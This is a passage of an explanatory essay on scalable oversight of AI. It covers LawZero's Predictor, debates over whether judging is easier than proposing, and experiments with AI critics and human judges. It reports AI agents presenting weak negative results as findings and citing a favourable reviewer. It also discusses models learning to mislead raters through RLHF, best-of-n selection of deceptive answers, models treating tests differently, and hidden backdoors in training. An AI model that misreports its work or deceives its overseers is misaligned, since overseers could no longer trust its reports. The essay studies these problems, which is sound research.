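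The Predictor can also help produce proposals. LawZero describes the whole system as a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator". In April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that people could ask the Predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose actions. In the flood example, a generator could write a thousand plans and the Predictor could rate each one. The council would still see only plans the generator wrote. Picking the best-rated of a thousand also favours plans whose risks the Predictor underestimates. Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics can show that such an agent is safe, but the published safety argument covers only the Predictor.

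That argument ends in a theorem, which states that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

Before training, all possible Predictors can be sorted into groups whose members fit the data about equally well. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues prove this bound but only argue that R and C are small. They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many false estimates that are consistent with one another, and C to be small because training never rewards harm. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, so it would not protect a council that builds a bad levee because of one wrong estimate.

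Progress in 2026 was mostly theoretical and organisational. The paper states what relabelling the training data must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and hoped to have 100 within a year. That month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks other AIs' harmful actions. Wiblin reports that a model on the scale of the leading companies' would cost billions, while LawZero had raised about $35 million. Wiblin also reports that critics fear the project will come too late to matter.

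Once a Predictor exists, people can compare its estimates with what happens. About one in ten of the floods it rates at 10% should occur. Checking its estimates of rare harms takes far more cases. If an approved action had a true risk of 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 such actions would still have a 5% chance of causing no harm. A Predictor that gave false estimates only on a few critical questions could pass any test of this kind, which is why Bengio and colleagues rely so heavily on their argument about training.

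### Learning from tasks that people can check

Developers could instead train an AI on tasks that people can check and hope that what it learns carries over to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will get good at designing new ones. The two tasks look alike, and a model that predicts the results well may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model learns to predict the results of bad tests.

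Some people in the industry expect broad training on checkable tasks to be enough, and today's models do write well even though writing has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because readers can tell good writing from bad, so people could train models directly on writing quality.

The honest persona provides some evidence that honesty can carry over to kinds of misbehaviour not seen in training. In an experiment by Dietz and colleagues with a smaller model, the persona was right 93.9% of the time on kinds of misbehaviour from its training and 90.6% of the time on new kinds. The accuracy of a simpler detector, which read the model's internal activity, fell from 88.2% to 81.0%.

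The persona was also very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless its training had covered them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model can invent a figure without representing it as false, so it has nothing to confess. They found this failure only because they had labelled examples of made-up statistics. Developers have no such labels for a hard-to-check task, and good results on every other kind of misbehaviour would not warn them of the problem. The same failure could leave a council unaware that its AI had invented the cost of a storm basin.

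Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on questions that somebody can answer but the model's trainers can't. Non-experts could train a model on a subject, and experts could then mark its work. Developers could also give a model the early notes from a research project that finished after the model's training cutoff and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. These tests would show how often honesty and skill carry over from easy tasks to harder ones. To trust the model on tasks that no expert can mark, developers would also need a theory of when this happens, which they do not yet have.

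### Does this assume what it has to show?

People would need to know that an AI is honest before relying on its reports, and that is hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty about generalisation, since nobody can measure performance on a task whose results nobody can evaluate. They suggest using better oversight to find out whether the training has carried over. That again relies on a human judge, though perhaps with easier questions to answer.

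Testers who plant a secret in an AI avoid circular reasoning within the test, because they know the secret without asking the AI. They still have to assume that the AI treats its own secrets as it treats planted ones, and a model that recognises a test might treat them differently.

Bengio replies that engineers can inspect the training instead of the answers. They can read the rules that decide what earns a reward and confirm that no rule depends on what happens after people read a forecast. This improves on guessing at motives from behaviour. But Bengio and colleagues admit that their formal version of the requirement is hard to confirm by testing the finished system, and that the Predictor could hold beliefs it cannot put into words. They therefore claim to have solved only part of the vault problem.

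Developers might also begin with an AI weak enough for people to check thoroughly, then use each generation to assess a slightly stronger one. But the risk of a mistake grows with each step. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60%. In his conversation with Wiblin, Bengio asked companies not to let untrusted AI systems design their successors.

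Supporters can add that people already rely on experts whose work they cannot check. Andrew Nathaniel Forde of KPMG Canada told Patriquin that drivers trust a bridge because an engineer signed the drawings, inspectors monitor it, and a professional body can end an engineer's career over a bad calculation. He said AI has no equivalent yet. Bridges also stand for years in public view, and engineers learn from the ones that fall, but developers would have to accept a powerful AI's safety assessment before the AI had a comparable record.

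## Whether judging a proposal is easier than making one

The four views differ first on whether people can recognise a good proposal they could not have written. If judging is much easier than proposing, a council can let an AI suggest any flood measure and reject the bad ones. If it isn't, a veto gives little protection, so the council has to write the list of options itself or find an AI whose suggestions it can trust without checking. Supporters of debate hope that an opponent's arguments can make judging easy enough.

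### Leike's examples

Leike's plan for automating alignment research depends on the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he calls this a very general property and gives examples from several fields.

One argument that judging a proposal is easier than making one comes from computer science. *NP* is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Suppose a city has prices for 40 possible drain repairs and wants a set that costs exactly $10 million. It has about 1.1 trillion sets to try, but anyone can check a proposed set by adding up its prices. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

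Leike's everyday examples are looser. Football fans can tell who is winning even if they play badly. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers assess their staff in far less time than the work takes, though not perfectly.

In most of these cases the judge sees a result. Fans have a scoreboard, and shoppers can read reviews by people who have used the phone. A council reading a page of flood plans has to judge them before seeing how any of them work. Leike grants that this may matter. He leaves open whether evaluating computer code is easier than writing it when the reviewer isn't allowed to run it, and says that rewriting the code could be easier than finding a flaw somebody has hidden in it. He also notes that nutritional supplements are often poor because buyers would need a laboratory to tell which ones contain what the label claims.

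His example from academic research is closer to the council's position. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours reviewing it. When the conference had two committees review the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) conclude more gloomily from the same kind of test that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

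Both descriptions can be true. Suppose two committees each accept 46 of the same 200 papers. If both accept 23 and both reject 131, they agree on 154 papers, or 77%, yet each rejects half of what the other accepts. Committees that chose their 46 papers at random would still agree about 65% of the time, mostly on rejections. So reviewers do detect something in 12 hours of reading, but much less than 77% suggests. Agreement also doesn't prove the reviewers are right, since both committees may make the same mistake.

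Leike also lists exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a squiggle is somebody's signature, and anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether an encrypted file contains one. His more worrying exception is work by someone who wants to deceive the reviewer. A person who controls only the random numbers in a model's training can plant a hidden fault in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will approve the training code.

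### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that the class NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is not evidence that checking is easy in general. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

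Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program halts or runs forever. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

Defenders of Leike's claim reply that a judge has to check only the program it is given, and may reject it. For example, a short program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the program halts. A judge who wanted a program that halts can reject this one and ask for a simpler one. One commenter compares this to asking for a pile of sand over six inches tall. If the pile is over six inches by less than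 a hair, the customer can ask for more sand instead of finding a better ruler.

This reply succeeds against the halting example. The example shows that checking isn't always easier, but people who delegate work rarely need to decide every possible case. However, a council that rejects every plan it can't follow will lose some good ones, and refusal protects only judges who notice that they can't follow something. Wentworth points out that an adversary would search for a program that the judge wrongly believes they understand, and the judge would have no reason to send it back.

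Wentworth's opponent in that exchange asked for an example of a security hole that is hard to confirm even after somebody points it out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such holes, so the lack of known examples means little. The opponent replied that difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm and see how quickly they become rarer as the time increases.

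The opponent also looked at results from a contest for writing malicious code that looks innocent, and reported that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, says that ordinary bugs are also much easier to confirm than to find. A good critic therefore makes a judge's job easier.

Someone who claims to have found a security hole in software can prove it by breaking in, which makes software a favourable case for Leike's argument. That kind of test isn't available for a levee, because nobody can send a flood at it to prove that it is weak.

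### Proposals that only look good

The two sides also argued in the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's post proposing an AI that helps with alignment research. Wentworth argued that if people select AI-written ideas for looking promising, they also select ideas that fool them. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. He said that evaluation is no easier than generation where this is the main problem.

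The first half of the charge, that selection makes judging harder, is sound, and Shapira and colleagues' proof about training on ratings supports it. The second half doesn't follow, because how hard judging becomes depends on how easily a bad idea can pass for a good one.

Christiano replied that this varies by field. Mathematicians find it far easier to recognise a good proof than to produce one, and he thought the same was true of much of physics and computer science, even without formal statements to check. In other fields, everything depends on complicated judgements, and recognising good work is not much easier than doing it. He put alignment research somewhere in the middle, with some parts much easier to evaluate than others.

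Wentworth answered that evaluation is easy in fields whose basic concepts have precise, robust definitions, and that it gets hard even in physics where nobody has a good mathematical description of the thing under study. Alignment research doesn't yet have such definitions. Christiano still didn't think this showed that evaluation was as hard as generation, because people can recognise a good definition more easily than they can invent one.

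The history of cryptography supports part of each position. Another commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning what makes any cipher secure, and still nobody can prove that AES is secure. Christiano maintained that recognising a good cipher is easier than making one. He may well be right about cryptographers, because designers need the same background knowledge as judges. But the example shows that much of the work of judging comes before anyone reads the proposal. The NeurIPS reviewers bring years of training to their 12 hours, and a council without that training can't make up for it by spending longer on the proposal.

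Leike conceded in the same discussion that a strong form of his claim, that unaided people never accept a bad alignment proposal, was unlikely to be true, though he wasn't certain it would fail for the first useful systems. He relies on the weaker claim that people with AI help can evaluate such proposals more easily than they can produce them. He added that accepting a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one, because an AI can always write more.

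### Counting the bad plans

One participant put numbers on Wentworth's charge. A document of 10,000 bits can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of these are coherent English, 2²⁰⁰ of those are alignment plans that look promising to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of the promising plans would work. An AI that picks at random among the promising plans then has a chance of

2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰

of picking one that works, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Selecting harder for appearance doesn't help, because all these plans already look promising. The AI would need another 100 bits of selection, and they would have to come from something that tracks the truth.

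Closer reading would rule out more misleading plans. One commenter guessed that 2³⁰⁰ plans might pass a quick rating during training, 2²⁰⁰ might pass after a month of thought by an expert such as Christiano, and 2¹⁵⁰ might pass after five years. By these guesses, only about one in 10¹⁵ of the plans that passed even the five-year review would work.

Christiano objected that the same count applies to people. Almost every convincing document that a human researcher could write is also wrong, yet human researchers produce convincing nonsense far less often than that would suggest. He thought the argument missed what matters, because it gives the same answer however well the judge can evaluate. Wentworth replied that people can observe their own thinking as they work, so they can trust the process that led to a plan as well as the plan itself.

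That reply explains why people do better than the count predicts, but it also concedes that the count doesn't settle the question. What matters is how often the proposer writes each kind of plan. Let g be the share of its plans that would work, a the chance that a working plan passes review, and b the chance that a failing plan passes. Then

P(plan works | it passes) = g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b)

Suppose 1% of an AI's plans would work, and 90% of those pass review. If only 1 in 1,000 of the failing plans also passes, about 90% of the plans that pass would work. If half of the failing plans pass, under 2% of the plans that pass would work. The calculation doesn't use the number of bad plans that somebody could write.

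The counting argument therefore applies to an AI that searches for anything a reviewer will approve, because such a search raises b. Armstrong's siren worlds depend on the same effect. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that writes the kinds of plans careful researchers write. One commenter suggested training an AI only to imitate existing alignment research. This would avoid rewarding the AI for fooling anyone, although it could still have hidden aims. The protection would weaken if developers then trained the imitator on people's ratings of its ideas.

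### Research that only argument can test

If fields differ, a judge needs to know which kind of field a proposal belongs to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they only check whether a number went up, such as how accurately a model predicts text from the internet. In ordinary science, they have to interpret results, but they can test a theory's predictions by experiment and may find that the theory is wrong. In *conceptual research*, people think about a claim, argue about it and come to a view, but they never get a result that shows who was right.

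Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging ordinary science and a fairly weak one in conceptual fields such as philosophy, futurism and political debate, where disagreements last much longer. This is his reading of history, not a measurement, and lasting disagreement is only indirect evidence of bad judgement. Still, if experts have argued about a question for decades, a judge who finds an AI's answer convincing should not be very confident that it is right.

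On this account, much alignment research is ordinary science. Researchers who claim that a training method reduces reward hacking can train a model with it and count the hacks. Other work is conceptual, including overall strategies and *safety cases*, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A subject can also move from one kind to the other, like AI deception, which researchers discussed mostly in theory until models became capable enough for experiments.

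Carlsmith counts research as conceptual if it cannot be tested before people need a verdict. That deadline can make plain engineering questions hard to judge. Whether a levee will hold back a once-in-50-years flood is a factual question, but a five-year trial has only about a 10% chance of including such a flood. Engineers can test a scale model, but somebody still has to judge whether the model behaves like the river.

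Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about automating alignment research, at least if the AIs aren't scheming. He expects developers to need mostly testable research to build an AI that does alignment research as well as top experts. They could then use its experiments to improve how people judge conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues think the plan is more likely to fail, because each new generation of AIs needs a safety assessment that is hard to check. Carlsmith agrees that such an assessment is partly conceptual. The two sides disagree about how much of this conceptual work people can do before they have to rely on AIs.

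### Research ideas before and after a trial

Experiments can show how well experts judge research ideas on paper. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) began with ideas from an earlier study on language models, some from human experts and some from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts who didn't know the source had rated the AI's ideas higher, particularly for novelty.

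Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers chose their topics but were randomly assigned their ideas. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method, and they spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 experts, who again didn't know whether an idea came from a person or the AI, reviewed the papers and code. All scores run from 1 to 10.

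| | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas after the trial | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the trial, but lower after it. Their scores fell significantly more on each measure, so the ratings on paper had overstated their quality relative to the human ideas. The study doesn't establish that the AI's ideas were worse in the end, because the final differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once.

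In most cases, the ratings of individual ideas before the trial were also only weakly correlated with their ratings after it. For the excitement scores of AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so a funder who picked the AI ideas that most excited the experts before the trial would have done no better than chance, and perhaps worse.

Careless work on the AI's ideas doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers thought the researchers had followed both kinds of idea about equally faithfully, and gave the code for both the same average score. The researchers did spend about 19 fewer hours on an AI idea, which may account for some of the difference. Reviewers also had results to judge after the trial, whereas with the written proposals they had to guess whether a method would work.

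How the ideas were selected may also have contributed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI system produced 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. If the ranking favoured ideas that read well, the experts saw the ones that looked best, as Wentworth's charge would predict. To test this, researchers would have to carry out a random sample of the AI's ideas alongside the top-ranked ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so these results are better evidence about human judges than about current models' ideas.

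### Judges who had already done the research

Kirgis and colleagues tested a newer model and used better-prepared judges. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. For each question, an author from the original team then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

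The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the authors said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. The agents went wrong later, when they tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours and presented weak negative results as findings. A judge who had seen only the opening plans would have had little reason to expect these failures.

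The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. Two papers are also a very small sample, although a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers unambiguously poor and have released materials so that other experts can check.

These judges were unusually well qualified because they had spent months answering the same questions. A council can't expect to find such a judge for a measure that nobody has studied. The arrangement also saves much less work than Leike hoped, since somebody has to do the research before grading the AI's version.

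In the experiment, a separate AI reviewer read the agents' drafts as they worked, without seeing how they had produced them. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the experts made later. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that models may check research better than they do it. They add that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Researchers could test its accuracy by mixing the experts' own papers in with the agents' drafts.

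The agents didn't make good use of the criticism anyway. The AI reviewer listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, adding caveats where they needed a new approach. When one outside reviewing tool rated early drafts more favorably than the others did, both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts. An AI reviewer with that bias could help an engineer find an error in a flood plan but would be less useful for deciding whether the plan was worth pursuing.

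### What people can judge on paper

People can judge a proposal from its text alone when it contains everything they need for a check with a definite result. A mathematical proof meets this condition, and so does the claim that half a metre of water over 216 hectares amounts to 1,080,000 cubic metres. People can also often confirm a specific fault once somebody has pointed it out. In all these cases, they have to be free to reject anything they can't follow.

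It usually takes a trial to find out whether a new method will work. The experts in Si and colleagues' study couldn't tell from a written idea how the project would turn out, even though they knew their field. The trial has to be safe to run, finish before the decision is due and measure what people care about. Paying ten farmers for one season meets the first two conditions, but it reveals little about floods if the season is dry. Taking a supplement is also a trial, but most buyers learn nothing from it because they can't measure the effect.

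Trials also take a lot of work. At 103 hours each, trials of all 4,000 seed ideas on a single topic would take 412,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work for one person. People will therefore still have to judge written proposals to choose which ideas to try. They could also try some ideas picked at random, as Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest for research projects, to learn whether their choices are better than chance.

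Some proposals can't be checked conclusively or tested in time. Nobody can confirm that a list of flood measures leaves out nothing important, and developers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would behave well if it had the chance to take control. Arguing about such a proposal may expose mistakes, but a judge who finds none has learned little about whether the proposal is right.

Carlsmith suggests that when people can't evaluate a piece of work, they can look at the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote it. Colleagues often have good reason to believe that a human researcher was trying to get the answer right. Developers have much less evidence that an AI was trying to do so.

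## Whether AI critics keep judges accurate on open-ended answers

The second question that divides the four views is whether an AI that looks for faults makes a judge more accurate, especially when another AI is choosing answers to win the judge's approval. It should help, because people can often confirm a fault once somebody points it out. The case for debate depends on critics helping. If they don't, a council that lets an AI propose flood measures gains little from having a second AI attack them.

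### Why the best-looking answer misleads

Keeping the best-looking of many drafts can favour a rare bad answer, as in the earlier example of a misleading score, and the risk grows quickly. Suppose an AI is equally likely to write any of ten answers. Nine are right, and the tenth is false but looks best to the judge. If the AI writes n drafts, each drawn afresh from the same ten, and submits the best-looking one, the judge receives the false answer whenever it turns up at all. With one draft, the chance of that is 10%. With n drafts, it is

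1 − 0.9ⁿ

which comes to 41% for five drafts and 88% for twenty. Researchers call this *best-of-n* selection. The AI is no less able than before, since nine in ten of its drafts are still right.

A critic can lower these figures by exposing the false answer. Suppose it succeeds four times in five, independently on each draft, and the judge then drops that draft. The chance that a draft is false and gets past the critic falls from 10% to 2%. With twenty drafts, the false answer gets past the critic at least once 33% of the time, about the same risk as four drafts without a critic. The critic therefore allows more drafts at a given level of risk, but the risk still rises with each draft added.

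Training on human ratings applies a similar pressure and can teach a model to mislead people, as Wen and colleagues report in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that critiques by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries. Critics can also invent flaws. In the 2022 study, larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise, so a critic has to improve fast enough to keep up with the proposer.

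### When the adviser picks its own side

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested how adding an opponent affects a judge's accuracy when the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. The study used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, on subjects from reading comprehension to mathematics, each with one right and one wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both adviser and opponent, and the judges were mostly weaker models. The judge heard only the adviser in open consultancy, while in open debate an opponent also defended the other answer.

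The adviser preferred the right answer on 88% of the questions about a passage that only it could read, 84% of the text questions where the judge had the same information, and 71% of the questions with images. When the adviser was wrong, judges in open consultancy did badly, because they found it about as convincing as when it was right. Judges in open debate were slightly less likely than those in open consultancy to accept the adviser's right answers, but much more likely to reject its wrong ones.

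This difference may not show up in a judge's overall accuracy. Suppose judges in consultancy accept 90% of the adviser's answers, right or wrong, while judges in debate accept 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If the adviser is right on 800 of 1,000 questions, both methods produce 740 correct verdicts, but judges accept 180 of the 200 wrong answers in consultancy and 100 in debate. In the experiment, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy on the hidden-passage questions. On the others, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. Developers who train an AI on the verdicts should still worry more about false approvals, because each one rewards the AI for a wrong answer.

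The adviser in this experiment did not quite choose which answer to argue for. Kenton and colleagues assigned it each answer in turn, then reused the transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one it gave when they asked it directly. They also did not train it to be convincing. A commenter on the forum post *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* suggested a harder test, which would train the adviser to be convincing and give it a slight preference for bad answers. If it still argued for the truth, the pull towards honesty would have to be strong.

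When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, a debate between AIs with assigned sides led to answers that were little or no better than those the judge gave alone. More rounds of argument didn't help either.

It is also unclear whether judges can keep up as debaters improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran debates on questions about common misconceptions and found that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. The second finding would be reassuring for a council, whose members won't get more capable as AI does. However, all the debates drew on the same set of questions, so the more capable judges may have done better because they already knew more of the answers, rather than because they were better at following the arguments.

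### What people do with an AI's answer

Most of these judges were language models standing in for people. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), an early study with human judges, reported results favourable to debate, but its judges started with no strong opinion on the questions. Council members who have just read a confident page from an AI may already have one.

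Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put people in something like that position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They guessed alone and then questioned GPT-3.5, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT. The researchers told them the model was right most of the time and chose the questions so that its own answer was right on three of the four.

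Before the conversation, half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate. After the conversation, this group was right 73% of the time and the other group 69%. The groups' improvements did not differ significantly, and always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%. Reading both sides did help on the questions the model got wrong, as Kenton and colleagues had found with AI judges, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

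The second study gave people more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. Freelancers with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time, so after about 1,700 hours of research in total, the freelancers did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

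The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even when they could earn $15 for each question they got right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took support for any one of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. For example, an engineer who confirms nine true statements about a river may become more confident in the same answer's false conclusion about levees.

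The list of things to look up was a weak critic. Experts thought only about 40% of its items were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, though two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but their results suggest an easy precaution. The city's engineer could write down her own view of the options before she opens the AI's page.

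Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a study by Bowman and colleagues, which had found that people with an AI's help answered hard questions better than either could alone. In the data on factual questions, people who talked with the model for longer were right less often. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people answered when they knew and deferred to the AI when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the AI knows everything the person does.

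In the peer-reviewed version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the researchers caution that their results cover only the simple methods they tried and are only weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Recchia has since worked with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues to examine free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives more reason for hope about people. It recorded what judges believed before each debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. People corrected their judgements through debate, but weaker AI judges did not. Judges who started out less confident gained more. If this holds up, experiments that use a weak model as the judge may underestimate how much debate can help a person, at least one who hasn't already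 accepted the AI's answer.

### A critic for answers the AI writes itself

The hardest part of judging a proposal is that the AI decides what to propose, and a two-option question leaves that out. Elasky and colleagues let the AI write its own answer. A *proposer* wrote a solution to a problem, and a *critic*, a second copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed. Each then made two statements, without seeing the other's statement for that round. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution in two statements without a critic.

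The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 score for spotting right answers and the F1 score for spotting wrong ones, so a judge can't do well just by approving everything. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves all 100 is 60% accurate, but scores 0.75 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.38.

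The table shows how many hundredths of a point the critic added. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem for itself when its verdict was correct.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
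| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two rows show no effect. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions, so part of that gain depends on how the task is worded. In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. On code, for example, the critic could name an input that would make the program fail. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not improve accuracy on code as much as the critic did, so the benefit didn't come just from more text or computing.

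### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found that a pair gained only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statement as a claim to check. The judges in the last two rows mostly summarised what the critic said and checked less than they had with no critic. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The researchers call the rule a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

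The result also bears on Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation. In every pair, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, solving 60% to 74% of the problems and judging 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. The difference reflects real skill, because a checker that approved everything would be right only about as often as the proposer. Yet two of the five pairs gained nothing, because their judges were already about as good at checking as their critics were. So even if an AI finds it easier to criticise flood plans than to write them, its criticism helps a council only if it identifies faults that the engineer would miss.

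It is less certain that the successful judges were checking the critic's work. Their scores came within 3 points of the critic's own, as they would have if the judges had simply copied it. The researchers' later figures for the three pairs that worked on code include cases where the critic was wrong. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of a class of answers that it labels correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics tend to err on harder problems, so some of this drop would have happened even if the judge had checked. But the high rates of checking in the table come only from correct verdicts, so they don't show what the judge did when the critic misled it. The researchers now suspect that the judges often accepted the critic's verdicts without checking them.

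Other evidence on checking is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that asking weak judges to reason before deciding either made no difference or made their judgments worse, perhaps because they then trusted their own poor reasoning over a better argument. A judge who can't check well may do better by deferring to a good critic. Deferring is reasonable only if the judge has grounds to trust the critic, and the council lacked such grounds for trusting the proposer.

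The critic and the judge in every pair also came from the same model family, so they may have missed the same flaws. A critic from another company might raise different objections.

### A reader's objection to the score

One reader objected that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly, because it rewards a judge for splitting verdicts evenly. If half of all answers are right, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random scores about 0.40, although both are right half the time. A judge who hears only the proposer tends to approve more answers, so a critic could raise the score just by making the judge more sceptical of every answer.

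The objection is correct in principle but explains little of the result. With the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge approved 79% of answers after a debate and 86% after a consultancy. Random judges with those approval rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a gap of about one point, compared with the real gap of fourteen. The researchers also calculated *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of right answers the judge approves and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Random judges score 50% on this measure however often they approve. On this measure, the three gains were 13.1, 14.0 and 14.3 points, larger than the gains of 7.6 to 10.9 points in plain accuracy.

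Another weakness is that comparing debate only with consultancy can make the critic look more helpful than it is. The researchers later added mathematics problems, where the judge with the gpt-oss pair scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposer's answer, without any arguments, so the debate helped only by undoing the damage of one-sided advocacy. The results for the larger Qwen pair on code are more impressive, since the judge scored 0.66 on the answer alone and 0.83 with the critic. A council should therefore compare any critic with the page alone, because an AI that defends its own page may leave readers worse off than if they had read only the page.

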